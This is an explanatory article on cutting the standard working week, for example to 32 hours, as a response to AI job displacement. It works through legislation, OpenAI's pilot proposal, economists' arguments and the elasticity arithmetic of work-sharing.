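# Shorter working hours as a policy response to job loss from AI

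## What would a shorter working week as an answer to AI job loss involve?

The standard working week is the number of hours, set by law or agreement, beyond which overtime rules apply. In the United States it has been 40 hours since 1940. Several politicians, economists and AI companies now want to lower it, usually to 32 hours over four days, because they expect AI to take over some of the work people do today. They argue that if a company can do the same work in fewer hours, it can shorten everyone's week instead of dismissing some of its staff.

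Campaigns for shorter hours are much older than AI. Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*, recalls that the labour leader Eugene Debs was calling for an eight-hour day in 1890, when many Americans worked 12-hour shifts six or seven days a week. Ford gave its factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week in 1926. Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, which set a 44-hour week and lowered it to 40 within two years. Debs based his case on workers' dignity, while the newer argument is about displacement, the loss of tasks or jobs because a machine or AI system now does the work.

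Suppose 100 people in an office process insurance claims for 40 hours a week each. Employment (the number of people in work) is 100. Total hours (employment multiplied by average hours per worker) are 4,000. If AI tools let the office process the same claims in 3,200 hours, the manager can keep 80 people at 40 hours or all 100 at 32. Total hours are the same either way, but employment differs. Keeping all 100 is an example of work-sharing, which means cutting hours per worker so that more people keep or find jobs.

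The two choices cost different amounts. Suppose each person earns $1,000 a week and costs the office another $200 in payroll taxes and health insurance. The hourly labour cost, meaning everything an employer pays for an hour of work, is $30 at first. If the office keeps 80 people on 40 hours, the hourly cost stays at $30 and the weekly bill falls from $120,000 to $96,000. If it keeps all 100 on 32 hours at the same weekly pay, known as a pay-preserving cut, the hourly cost rises to $37.50 and the bill stays at $120,000. Leaving aside what the AI costs, the office is then no worse off than before, but it gives up the $24,000 a week that dismissals would have saved. Much of the dispute over the policy is about who should get that money.

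If AI saves less time than the shorter week takes away, the employer is left short of hours. Suppose the office still needs 3,600 hours of work a week. Its 100 people on 32 hours supply only 3,200, so the manager has to hire 12 or 13 more, pay overtime or let claims pile up. Hiring would create the jobs that supporters want, but it would also raise the weekly wage bill by an eighth, to about $135,000.

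### Four ways to cut hours

Nobody has yet tried a general cut in working hours as a response to AI, so the evidence comes from four older measures that differ considerably.

| Instrument | Who decides | Does weekly pay fall? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower standard week by law | The legislature, for every employer the law covers | Depends on the law: it may protect pay, subsidise employers or leave pay to bargaining | Until lawmakers change it |
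| Negotiated cut | Employers and unions, for a company or an industry | Depends on the bargain: workers often accept smaller raises or lower pay in return | As long as the agreement runs |
| Short-time work | The employer applies and a public agency approves | Yes, but public money replaces part of the loss | Temporary by design |
| 100-80-100 scheme | The employer, voluntarily | No | A fixed trial, after which the employer chooses |

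Short-time work, known in Germany as Kurzarbeit, is for companies that cut hours but keep their staff during a temporary downturn. The 100-80-100 model means full pay for 80 percent of the hours, with unchanged output.

Success with one of these approaches is weak evidence that another will work. Companies that volunteer for a trial probably expect to cope with shorter hours, while a law applies to hospitals and restaurants as well as software firms, whether or not they expect to cope. Short-time work is designed for temporary drops in demand for workers, but demand may not return if AI has taken over their tasks.

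### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a voluntary version on 6 April 2026 in "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper described in Angelo (2026), *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. The paper also proposes taxes on automated labour and a national wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance (The Next Web, 2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* quotes one sentence from it on working time. Governments would encourage employers and unions to run time-limited trials of a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay, provided that output and service quality do not drop. The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both.

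This is the 100-80-100 rule with encouragement from government. Producing in 32 hours what used to take 40 requires 25 percent more output per hour (40/32 = 1.25). If output per hour rises by a share *g* while total output and staff stay the same, a week of *h* hours shrinks to *h*/(1 + *g*). A 10 percent gain therefore shortens a 40-hour week to about 36.4 hours. A 50 percent gain shortens it to about 26.7 hours, so a company on a 32-hour week would still have more staff than it needs. Because output stays constant, a successful pilot also creates no vacancies, so it can protect people who already have jobs but does not directly help those who have lost theirs.

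It is unclear how firmly OpenAI supports the idea. On its page for the paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000 each, plus credits for using its models.

### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

The main legislative proposal is the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in the United States. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, first introduced it in 2021, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont reintroduced it on 8 September 2026. The Act would lower the number of weekly hours after which employers must pay time and a half, but it would still allow a 40-hour week.

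The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, which Sanders introduced in 2024, would lower the weekly overtime threshold to 38 hours at least 180 days after enactment. The threshold would then fall to 36 hours in the second year, 34 in the third and 32 after that. WPXI's *Bill introduced to cut full-time workweek to 32 hours, or pay overtime* (2026) gives the same four steps, over four years, for the new bill. Employers would also have to pay time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Federal law currently has no daily overtime rule, and this one would make it expensive to fit a full week into a few very long days.

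An employer may not reduce an affected worker's "total workweek compensation rate" or benefits because of the change. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*, quotes the same phrase from the 2026 text. The meaning is clear for someone who moves from 40 hours to 32. If they earned $1,000 a week, they still do, and their hourly pay rises from $25 to $31.25. The meaning is less clear for someone whose employer keeps the 40-hour week. If the $1,000 now counts as pay for 32 hours, the other eight cost $46.88 each and the week costs $1,375. If the rate stays at $25 and the last eight hours earn the overtime premium, the week costs $1,100, which still doesn't reduce weekly pay. On that second reading, a 40-hour week costs the employer only $100 more than a 32-hour week, which is a reason to keep the longer week. The sponsors presumably intend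 the first reading, but the wording is open to dispute. It is also doubtful that a ban on *reducing* pay would limit what an employer offers a new recruit.

The Act covers only nonexempt employees, meaning those protected by the overtime rules of the Fair Labor Standards Act. According to the Department of Labor, the law exempts executive, administrative, professional and outside sales staff, and certain computer employees. Exemption generally depends on a worker's duties, not their job title, and requires a salary of at least $684 a week. That salary floor is so low that it protects few people by itself. In *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), a release about a different bill, the Office of Rep. Mark Takano put the share of full-time salaried workers who qualify for overtime on salary alone at 8 percent, down from nearly 63 percent in 1975. Other salaried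 workers qualify because of their duties, and most hourly-paid workers also qualify. A call-centre agent would normally get the 32-hour threshold, but the exemptions are awkward for a policy about AI because they would often exclude salaried programmers, even though AI already writes a great deal of code.

The last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HR 10323* (2026), is the bill's referral to the House Committee on Education and Workforce on the day it was introduced. There is no sign of a hearing or vote since. Analysts rate its chances as slim in a divided Congress, according to *Senate bill aims to reduce work week to 32 hours* (Briscoe, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

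In 2026 the bill's sponsors argue mostly on grounds of fairness. The Office of Rep. Mark Takano, in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), contrasts a 93.2 percent rise in American workers' productivity since 1979 with a 33.7 percent rise in wages, and lists endorsements from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and from unions of car workers, nurses and service staff. Richard Trumka, the AFL-CIO's president when Takano first introduced the bill, made the claim about jobs more explicitly. CMM's *Four-day Workweek Bill Introduced* quotes him as saying that shorter hours at full pay make sense because the change "spreads work hours to more workers and minimizes unemployment". Fairness and lower unemployment are separate aims, because a law could give millions of people a free day without reducing unemployment.

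### The case for it, and the objections

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College who studies companies with four-day weeks, has made the fullest case for shorter hours as a response to AI. She presented it in testimony to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on 9 October 2025. In that testimony, *AI's Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children and Families*, Schor (2025) argues that governments should have a policy in place before they know how AI will affect jobs. She calls the evidence mixed, says that nobody will know for some time, and does not predict mass unemployment.

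Schor is more confident about who will gain from AI, because most companies can adopt it without consulting their workers or sharing the proceeds. A weaker job market would give companies even more bargaining power. Workers could take their share of higher productivity as higher pay or shorter hours. She calculates that the United States used less than 8 percent of its productivity growth between 1973 and 2019 to reduce hours, compared with 13 percent in Britain and between 25 and 38 percent in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France.

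If AI brings large productivity gains and the working week stays the same, Schor expects layoffs to accelerate, and she asks why employers would keep people "whose work is disappearing". She argues that a gradual move to a 32-hour week would give those people something to do. She expects companies to need government help to get there, since the five-day week also needed it and has not changed for 85 years. The companies she studies chose the four-day week themselves, and nearly all kept it. In a later analysis from 2026, reported by Sataua, she estimated that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million American workers move to a 32-hour week within a decade.

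Schor's testimony relies heavily on history. She argues that annual hours in rich countries fell from about 3,000 in 1870 to about 2,000 in 1970, so those economies had to replace a third fewer jobs than they otherwise would have. This is her reply to economists, who often cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that new machines do not cause lasting mass unemployment. The fall in hours is undisputed, but its effect on employment is harder to establish, because output and wages rose enormously over the same century and people may have worked less because they could afford to.

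She also puts the rise in American productivity since 1950 at 400 percent, but her own footnote has output per hour going from $22 to $83 by 2022, a rise of 277 percent, or just under 2 percent a year. At that rate, the 25 percent gain needed to offset the move to a 32-hour week would take about twelve years, even if none of it went to raises. The Act allows about four years. Unless AI speeds up productivity growth a great deal, employers would pay more for each unit of output for some years.

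Critics warn of staff shortages, higher operating expenses and higher consumer prices, Briscoe reports. David McIntosh, president of the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth, believes the measure would lead to the loss of jobs and benefits, according to WPXI. Becker's Hospital Review's *32-hour workweek reaches Senate* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy told a Senate hearing on the bill in March 2024 that it would threaten small businesses that already cannot find enough workers. The statistician Liberty Vittert told the same hearing that there was too little evidence to support a four-day week for all companies in all sectors. Many economists reject the premise that an economy has a fixed amount of work for a government to share out, which they call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Others fear that higher labour costs would give employers another reason to automate.

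Cassidy's objection depends on the state of the labour market. A shorter week makes shortages worse where employers cannot fill posts. If AI leaves many people looking for work, the objection is much weaker, at least in occupations where those people could do the vacant jobs. Vittert's objection is about evidence.

### How researchers measure the effect

Much of that evidence rests on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change in a similar group that was not affected. Suppose a law shortens the week in large companies only, and their employment then grows by 5 percent. A booming economy may explain all of that growth. If employment in small companies, which kept the old week, grew by 4 percent over the same period, researchers subtract 4 from 5 and attribute 1 percentage point to the law. This removes the effect of anything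 that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a fall in interest rates. The method works only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers cannot observe that, so they usually check whether the growth rates matched in the years before. The estimate is also wrong if the government gave large companies a tax cut along with the shorter week, because the method cannot separate the two effects. Another error arises if large companies hired their extra staff away from small ones, because the same workers then count as a gain in one group and a loss in the other.

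## Does cutting hours per worker put more people in work?

A simple equation connects the number of people in work to the length of their week:

*N* = *Y* / (*a* × *h*)

Here *N* is employment, *Y* is output, *a* is output per hour and *h* is hours per worker. The equation is an accounting identity, true by definition because output equals total hours multiplied by output per hour. Suppose the claims office described earlier processes one claim per hour of work, or 4,000 a week. With output unchanged, a 25 percent rise in *a* lowers *N* from 100 to 4,000 / (1.25 × 40) = 80. A 32-hour week returns *N* to 100, because 1.25 × 32 = 40.

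The identity does not establish causation. A shorter week could reduce output or raise output per hour, and it increases employment only if these changes are too small to offset the cut in hours.

*Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, an October 2026 post by the American economist Dean Baker, applies the same arithmetic to the whole United States. About 150 million people working 1,800 hours a year work a total of 270 billion hours. Baker supposes that AI raises productivity by a third within a decade, and concludes that the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker. He mistakenly cut the hours by a third. Dividing them by one and a third, as he should have, gives 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. Productivity would have to rise by half to reduce the total to 180 billion.

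With the correction, workers gain less time off. Baker describes 1,200 hours as a 30-hour week with 12 weeks of holiday, about 10 percent below the German average of 1,330 hours. At 1,350 hours, Americans would work slightly more than Germans do now, and a 30-hour week would leave seven weeks of holiday. His main point still holds, since Germans already work about that many hours a year. But he leaves out pay, as one of his readers noticed. Someone working 1,350 hours would earn what they used to earn on 1,800 if hourly pay also rose by a third, but a quarter less if it stayed the same.

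In *AI, Unemployment and Work* (April 2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok compares two hypothetical effects of AI, 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week. The first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, yet both cut working hours by 40 percent. Tabarrok concludes that the difference is in distribution, which governments can influence more easily than they can influence AI's effect on total work. He suggests declaring an "AI dividend" and creating more holidays.

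Total hours are the same in his two cases, but individual incomes differ. Suppose 100 people each earn $1,000 for a five-day week. With 40 percent unemployment, 60 still earn $1,000 and 40 earn nothing. On a three-day week at the same hourly rate, all 100 earn $600. The wage bill is $60,000 either way, but in the first case 40 people bear the whole loss. People who like the idea of a three-day week presumably imagine keeping the $1,000, which would require a two-thirds rise in hourly pay and a wage bill of $100,000. Anyone confident of being among the 60 would expect to lose $400 a week by agreeing to share the work.

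### The lump-of-labour objection

Baker and Tabarrok both hold output fixed, an assumption economists criticise as the lump-of-labour fallacy. Output tends to change when output per hour rises. If each claim takes 20 percent less labour, the office can lower its price, and insurers may send it more claims. If the volume rises by 25 percent, the office still needs all 100 people for 40 hours. If it rises by 10 percent, the office needs 88. The lower price also leaves insurers with money to spend on other things, or the office's owners have that money if they keep the old price. Some of that spending creates jobs in other industries.

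The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) gives the usual reason to expect new jobs to appear: human wants have no limit, and many of today's industries did not exist a century ago. Farming, the standard example, employed 40 percent of American workers at the start of the twentieth century and employs less than 2 percent today (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). The people who would once have farmed found other work.

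Some managers already use AI to produce more in the same hours. In *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), Lichtenberg quotes an executive at the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet who says he cut eight hours of work to two and can now get 20 hours of work done. Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, expects to employ more people because he can take on more business. In both companies, total output rises with output per hour, and the working day does not get shorter.

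David Schloss coined the phrase "lump of labour" in 1891 to criticise workers who held back their effort on piece-work so that there would be enough work for everyone. The phrase did not originally concern the working week, and Schloss was sympathetic to the eight-hour day. Tom Walker, a long-standing defender of work-sharing, traces this history in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, a chapter from 2000. Walker complains that economists have since attributed the belief in a fixed amount of work to campaigners for shorter hours, although the campaigners have disowned it for more than a century.

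He also recounts a 1991 objection from Richard Layard and two colleagues that does not depend on what campaigners believe. They argued that a cut in hours might lower unemployment at first, but would also raise inflation, since workers can push for bigger raises when few people are looking for jobs. If the government is willing to accept higher inflation, it would do better to expand output, which creates jobs without giving up production. Otherwise, it will slow the economy until unemployment is back where it started, leaving the country with less output.

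This is a good argument in an ordinary labour market. It is weaker if AI has pushed unemployment so high that workers have little power to demand raises, because shorter hours could then reduce unemployment without setting off inflation. Supporters of a shorter week would still have to explain why governments shouldn't expand output instead, as Layard prefers. Their best answer is that extra spending might mostly create work for AI systems rather than people.

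### What supporters need to claim

The case for sharing work does not require the amount of work to be fixed, only that demand for labour has fallen and will not recover soon. If the claims office has lost 800 hours of work a week and new industries will take ten years to replace them, work is scarce for those ten years. The union leader Samuel Gompers made a stronger claim in 1887, quoted in *What's Wrong with the Case AGAINST Shorter Working Time?* (2011), that hours were too long "so long as there is one man who seeks employment and cannot obtain it". That goes too far, because some people are always between jobs, so every working week would be too long by this test.

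Tom Walker bases his own defence on fatigue. The British economist Sydney Chapman argued in 1909 that competition pushes hours past the point that is best for output. An employer who shortens the day gets better-rested workers, but a rival can hire them away for slightly more money, so no employer gains much by going first. If Chapman was right, output per hour rises when hours fall, and a law could produce a gain that companies would not achieve on their own.

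Tom Walker quantifies this using estimates that the economist Edward Denison published in 1962. When the working week falls from 42 hours to 37.8, output per hour rises by 4.9 percent and each worker's weekly output falls by 5.6 percent. Employers then need 5.9 percent more full-time staff to produce as much as before. They would need 11 percent more if rest didn't make workers more productive, so the productivity gain reduces the number of new jobs. John Rae, who campaigned for the eight-hour day in the 1890s, argued that it would not cure unemployment, for much the same reason. Walker replies that higher productivity lowers the cost of each unit of output, which lets companies cut prices, sell more and hire.

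His reply works only if hourly pay rises by less than productivity. If weekly pay stays the same when hours fall from 42 to 37.8, hourly pay rises by 11 percent and productivity by 4.9 percent, so labour costs per unit of output rise by almost 6 percent. The estimates also don't support a 32-hour week, the figure most current proposals use. Denison thought that output per hour peaked at 33.9 hours and that further cuts would reduce it, though this was a rough judgement about the jobs of his day and may be wrong for office work in 2026.

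### When demand for labour stays down

Whether AI will lower demand for labour, and for how long, is a separate question from whether the amount of work is fixed. The best-known framework for it comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks. It also makes production cheaper, so companies produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Companies also create new tasks in which people have an advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. For example, the claims office might need staff to hear appeals against the AI's decisions.

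Demand for labour falls if displacement outweighs the other two effects together. Schor summarises the American record since 1947 in her Senate testimony: displacement and reinstatement were roughly equal for four decades, but after 1987 displacement exceeded reinstatement and demand for labour stagnated. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the stagnation to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Stagnation is milder than the fall in demand that supporters of a shorter week have in mind, but it shows that new tasks don't automatically keep pace with automation.

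Deming and colleagues describe much of the same period very differently, finding that the years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in the American labour market for nearly 150 years. The two findings are compatible because Deming and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed, and that mix can change slowly while few new tasks appear.

The framework also implies that the supporters' claim about demand is most likely to be true when employers can least afford to cut hours without cutting pay. Suppose AI does 800 hours of the office's weekly work, which used to cost $24,000. If the AI costs $4,000 a week, the office has $20,000 with which to cut prices, raise pay or shorten the week. If the AI costs $22,000, it has only $2,000. Displacement is the same in both cases, but in the second the office has very little money to bring demand back or pay for shorter hours.

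*AI and the Economy* (2026) leaves open whether AI will follow earlier technologies, which destroyed particular jobs but created more through lower costs, larger markets and new industries. If AI does the same and the new jobs arrive within a year or two, a permanently shorter week would leave employers short of staff, and a temporary scheme would work better.

### Did shorter hours protect jobs in the past?

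Supporters of shorter hours often cite history. Schor points to the fall in annual hours from about 3,000 in 1870 to 2,000 in 1970, during which employment held up. Tabarrok makes the same point about the United States, where he says hours have fallen by 40 percent, to about 1,800 a year today, without a rise in unemployment.

Tabarrok's numbers, including the starting figure, come from Huberman and Minns's *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (2005). According to Our World in Data's *Weekly working hours* (2025), their weekly series covers full-time production workers outside farming, so it leaves out a large part of the workforce of 1870. The economic historian Robert Whaples also cites an estimate that annual hours in the United States rose by about 10 percent over the nineteenth century, so a comparison starting in 1800 would probably show a smaller fall.

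Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that shorter hours protected jobs. Schor's conclusion that a third fewer jobs needed replacing holds only if people working 3,000 hours in 1970 would have produced no more than they did in 2,000 hours. They would probably have produced more, earned more and spent much of the extra income. Assuming fixed output is reasonable for one office over a few months, but not for whole economies over a century.

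In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) attribute the decline to rising wages. A higher wage encourages longer hours because each hour off means more lost pay, but it also makes people richer, so they can afford more free time. If the second effect is slightly stronger, hours fall slowly as wages grow. Boppart and Krusell find that hours fall by a little less than 0.5 percent a year across countries. The drop from 3,000 hours to 2,000 averages 0.4 percent a year, so rising wages could account for it without any shortage of jobs.

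Shorter hours offset only a small part of the gain in American productivity during the twentieth century. Output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), while annual hours per worker fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. If output had stayed fixed, those two changes would have cut employment by about 79 percent, since 1 / (6 × 0.8) is 0.21. Employment grew instead, so output must have risen at least 4.8-fold.

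The decades after the Second World War are even harder for supporters to explain. Baker himself points out in *On the Money* (2026) that American productivity grew by roughly 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 without causing mass unemployment. At that rate, productivity rises by a third in a decade, the same gain he imagines from AI. Yet hours in the postwar United States show no trend, which Boppart and Krusell single out as an exception to the long decline. Americans absorbed the gain by producing and buying more. A shorter week may still be a good way to absorb the next gain, but it was not the only way.

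### Why Keynes's 15-hour week did not arrive

John Maynard Keynes expected hours to fall much further than they did. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a similar race between the two. Keynes called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He expected people to then share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, because most need some work to be content, not because they would need the money.

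Keynes was about right on productivity but badly wrong on hours. The 15-hour week he predicted is 780 hours a year, whereas average annual hours in the countries that the OECD tracks ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 in 2024, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He also expected a sharp break with the past. American factory workers worked about 45 hours a week in the mid-1920s, according to a 1955 congressional report that Common Dreams quotes. At a decline of 0.5 percent a year, going from 45 hours to 15 would take about 220 years.

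One explanation is that people kept finding new things to want. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be better off than others, which he admitted might have no limit. He expected people to choose free time once they had met the first kind. Econlib argues that they kept working to satisfy new desires and will do the same with AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* instead attributes long hours to a coordination problem, in which competition prevents the shorter hours that technology would allow. Bargaining power also seems to matter. Huberman and Minns found that labour's strength and inequality influenced hours before 1913 much as they did after 1970.

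The effect of a law that shortens the week depends on which explanation is right. If people worked long hours because they preferred the income, the law would take away income they wanted unless it also protected their pay. If they worked long hours because nobody could cut back alone, it could give them free time they already wanted. Differences between rich countries suggest that preferences don't fully explain the long hours. Baker puts the average working year at 1,800 hours in the United States, 1,690 in Canada and 1,500 in France, and attributes the shorter years abroad to shorter weeks and legal rights to paid leave. But voters' preferences may have shaped those laws.

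The new-wants explanation is the most reassuring one about jobs, but a new want creates employment only if meeting it takes human work, a condition Keynes's critics could take for granted.

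## How does an employer respond when the working week is cut?

In the earlier example, the claims office moved its 100 people to 32 hours on full pay, which left it with 3,200 hours of staff time a week when it needed 3,600. The manager can pay overtime, hire more people, reorganise the work so that staff get more done each hour, process fewer claims, or buy more software.

If the working week is cut from 40 hours to 32 on full pay, a worker who costs $1,200 a week ($1,000 in pay and $200 in other costs) still costs the same, so the hourly labour cost rises by 25 percent, from $30 to $37.50. A cut to 36 hours would raise it by 11 percent, to $33.33.

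Overtime is the most expensive way to cover the missing 400 hours a week. Pay is now $31.25 an hour, so at time and a half, or $46.88 an hour, they cost $18,750. Hiring 12 or 13 people on 32 hours costs about $15,000 a week. Reorganising the work avoids both costs only if output per hour rises by 12.5 percent. Producing less means turning away one claim in nine. Software is worth buying if it does the missing work for less than the $15,000 that new staff would cost. When an hour of labour cost $30, software had to do the same work for less than $12,000, so the shorter week makes some software worth buying that was too expensive before.

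These figures assume that the basic hourly rate rises to protect weekly pay. One reading of the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would allow the rate to stay at $25 for people who keep working 40 hours. An hour of overtime would then cost $37.50, the same as an hour from a new recruit on $1,000 a week, and the manager would probably choose overtime because it requires no recruitment or training.

### A formula for the effect on jobs

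The elasticity of labour demand, written η, is the percentage fall in the labour employers want when its cost rises by one percent. It includes the reductions that come from producing less and from buying equipment to replace labour. Let *h* be the new working week as a share of the old one, so a move from 40 hours to 32 gives *h* = 0.8. Let *e* be the new output per hour divided by the old, so a 10 percent gain gives *e* = 1.1. Assume that weekly cost per worker stays the same.

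Each worker now produces *h* × *e* = 0.88 times as much as before. Because the worker costs the same, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by a factor of 1/0.88, or 13.6 percent. The employer responds by wanting less labour. Measured by what it can produce, the amount of labour wanted changes by a factor of (*h* × *e*)^η. Dividing by the output of each worker gives the number of people:

new employment / old employment = (*h* × *e*)^η / (*h* × *e*) = (*h* × *e*)^(η − 1)

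If η is 0.5, the employer wants 6.2 percent less labour, but each worker supplies 12 percent less, so employment rises by 6.6 percent. If η is 1, the labour the employer wants and the labour each worker supplies both fall by 12 percent, so employment does not change. If η is 1.5, the employer wants 17.4 percent less labour and employment falls by 6.2 percent. The table gives the change in employment for these and two other assumptions about output per hour.

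| Elasticity (η) | Output per hour unchanged | Output per hour up 10% | Output per hour up 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +11.8% | +6.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −10.6% | −6.2% | 0 |

If higher productivity fully makes up for the lost hours, *h* × *e* is 1 and the cut creates no jobs, whatever the elasticity. Supporters who promise both unchanged output and new jobs in the same company are therefore contradicting themselves. If productivity makes up for only part of the lost hours, the cut destroys jobs when the elasticity is above one.

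EEAG's *Longer Working Hours* (2005), a chapter by a group of European economists, derives almost the same formula for the opposite policy. In 2004 Siemens raised the working week at two German phone plants from 35 hours to 40 without raising pay. People disagreed about whether deals like this would create jobs or destroy them. By the formula, lengthening the week at the same pay creates jobs if η is above one, and shortening it creates them if η is below one. Deals like Siemens's could therefore create jobs at some companies and destroy them at others.

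The elasticity of labour demand depends on how long employers have to adjust. EEAG puts it at around two for a company with a fixed stock of equipment, dividing a typical estimate of how easily companies swap labour for capital (0.6) by the share of profits in output (0.3). But changing production methods takes time, so the elasticity is probably well below one within the first year. A cut in hours could therefore add jobs at first and reduce employment later. With an elasticity of two and a 10 percent productivity gain, the eventual job loss would be 12 percent.

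EEAG's figure is probably too pessimistic for many companies, because it assumes that a company cannot influence the price of what it sells. A company that can pass some of the extra cost to its customers will keep more staff. At the other extreme, a plant whose owner will close it unless costs fall has, in effect, an infinite elasticity.

*Myth of Worksharing* (Kapteyn, Kalwij and Zaidi, 2000) reviews a study by Alison Booth and Martin Ravallion that applied a similar test to real economies. Booth and Ravallion asked whether the elasticity with respect to hourly pay is smaller than pay's share of the total cost of a worker. In the claims office that share is $1,000 out of $1,200, so the elasticity would have to be below 0.83. The test predicted that a cut in hours would raise employment in Britain. The overall result for Australia was unclear, but the test predicted job gains in seven of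 the twelve industries examined there. The test relies on particular assumptions about how unions and employers bargain, but the split between industries is a good reason to doubt that any single elasticity is a suitable basis for a national law.

### Does rest raise output per hour?

The other unknown in the formula is *e*. Some of the best evidence on fatigue comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where government investigators recorded the hours and output of workers on piece rates. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 weekly observations on four groups, most of them women, whose average weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour week.

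For the same weekly hours, working on Sunday also lowered output by about 10 percent, and six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) used the same kind of records to examine whether a long week also lowers output in the weeks after it, when workers have had too little time to recover.

A cut from 70 hours to 56 would therefore have barely reduced the factories' output, and would have created almost no jobs. A cut from 40 to 32 falls within the range where output was proportional to hours. On this evidence *e* is about 1, which is less optimistic than Denison's guess that a 10 percent cut from 40 hours would lower output by only 6 percent. Employers would face a 25 percent rise in hourly cost, with no gain in hourly output from better-rested staff to offset it. An *e* of about 1 helps job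 creation if η is below one and hurts it if η is above one.

It's hard to know how well findings from munitions work apply to office work. The workers were making shells during a war, and Pencavel warns that the records may understate fatigue because they leave out those who were off sick. People who assess insurance claims presumably tire differently from people who machine fuses, and office workers, unlike lathe operators, may also have meetings they can cancel.

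Reorganisation gets harder as the cut gets deeper, because the productivity gain needed to maintain output grows faster than the cut. Brazil is considering reducing the working week from 44 hours to 40 or 36. Moving to 40 requires 10 percent more output per hour (44/40 = 1.1), while moving to 36 requires 22 percent more. *Jornada de trabalho, produtividade e informalidade* (2026), which models the proposal, gives this as a reason to consider 40 hours as an intermediate step, but does not estimate the gain from phasing in the cut.

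### If pay falls with hours

If weekly pay instead falls in proportion to hours, an hour of work still costs $25, leaving aside the $200 of other costs. The employer therefore has no reason to want fewer hours in total. If output per hour is also unchanged, employment rises by a factor of 1/*h*, whatever the elasticity. For a 32-hour week, that is 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 25 percent more people.

Adding the $200 back reduces the employment gain only a little. Each person now costs $800 in pay and $200 in other costs, or $31.25 an hour, which is about 4 percent more than before. This slightly overstates the increase, because some payroll taxes would fall along with pay. Employment rises by 22 percent if η is 0.5 and by 18 percent if it is 1.5. Empirical estimates are lower. Kapteyn and colleagues summarise a survey of studies by George Houpis, which found that a 10 percent cut in hours with hourly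 pay unchanged raises employment by between 5 and 8 percent.

This version of the policy is the most likely to create jobs, but existing staff lose a fifth of their wages. Some of them would look for other work to make up the difference. IZA World of Labor's *The effect of overtime regulations on employment* cites a Canadian study in which 7.6 percent of workers held second jobs in provinces with a 40-hour standard week, compared with 4.3 percent where the standard was 48 hours. Each second job taken for this reason is one that an unemployed person can't have. Other members of the household may also start looking for work to replace the lost income.

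### Why some employers choose longer hours

The formula assumes that everyone works the new standard week. A law that lowers the overtime threshold doesn't guarantee that they will, and in some companies it may lengthen the week. This argument comes from a 1988 model by the economists Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel, which Kapteyn and colleagues set out in detail.

Suppose a company's staff work 45 hours a week at $25 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours and weekly fixed costs of $200 per worker. If the overtime threshold falls to 32 hours and the basic rate stays the same, the weekly cost of each worker rises from $1,387.50 to $1,487.50, because eight more hours now earn the premium. But an extra hour from somebody already on overtime still costs $37.50. A company that needs a fixed amount of work done will therefore employ fewer people for longer hours. If the hourly rate rises to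 protect weekly pay, this effect is weaker but remains, because the cost of a worker on 45 hours rises by 30 percent and the cost of an extra hour by 25 percent.

The effect is different where people work exactly the standard week. The employer may cut hours to the new standard and hire more people, or may start using overtime. Companies whose staff already work less than the new standard have no reason to change. Japan's cut from 44 hours to 40 in 1994 fits this pattern fairly well. According to IZA World of Labor, hours fell most, by 2.8 a week, in companies whose preferred week was between the new and old standards. Companies that wanted a week longer than the old standard did not reduce hours.

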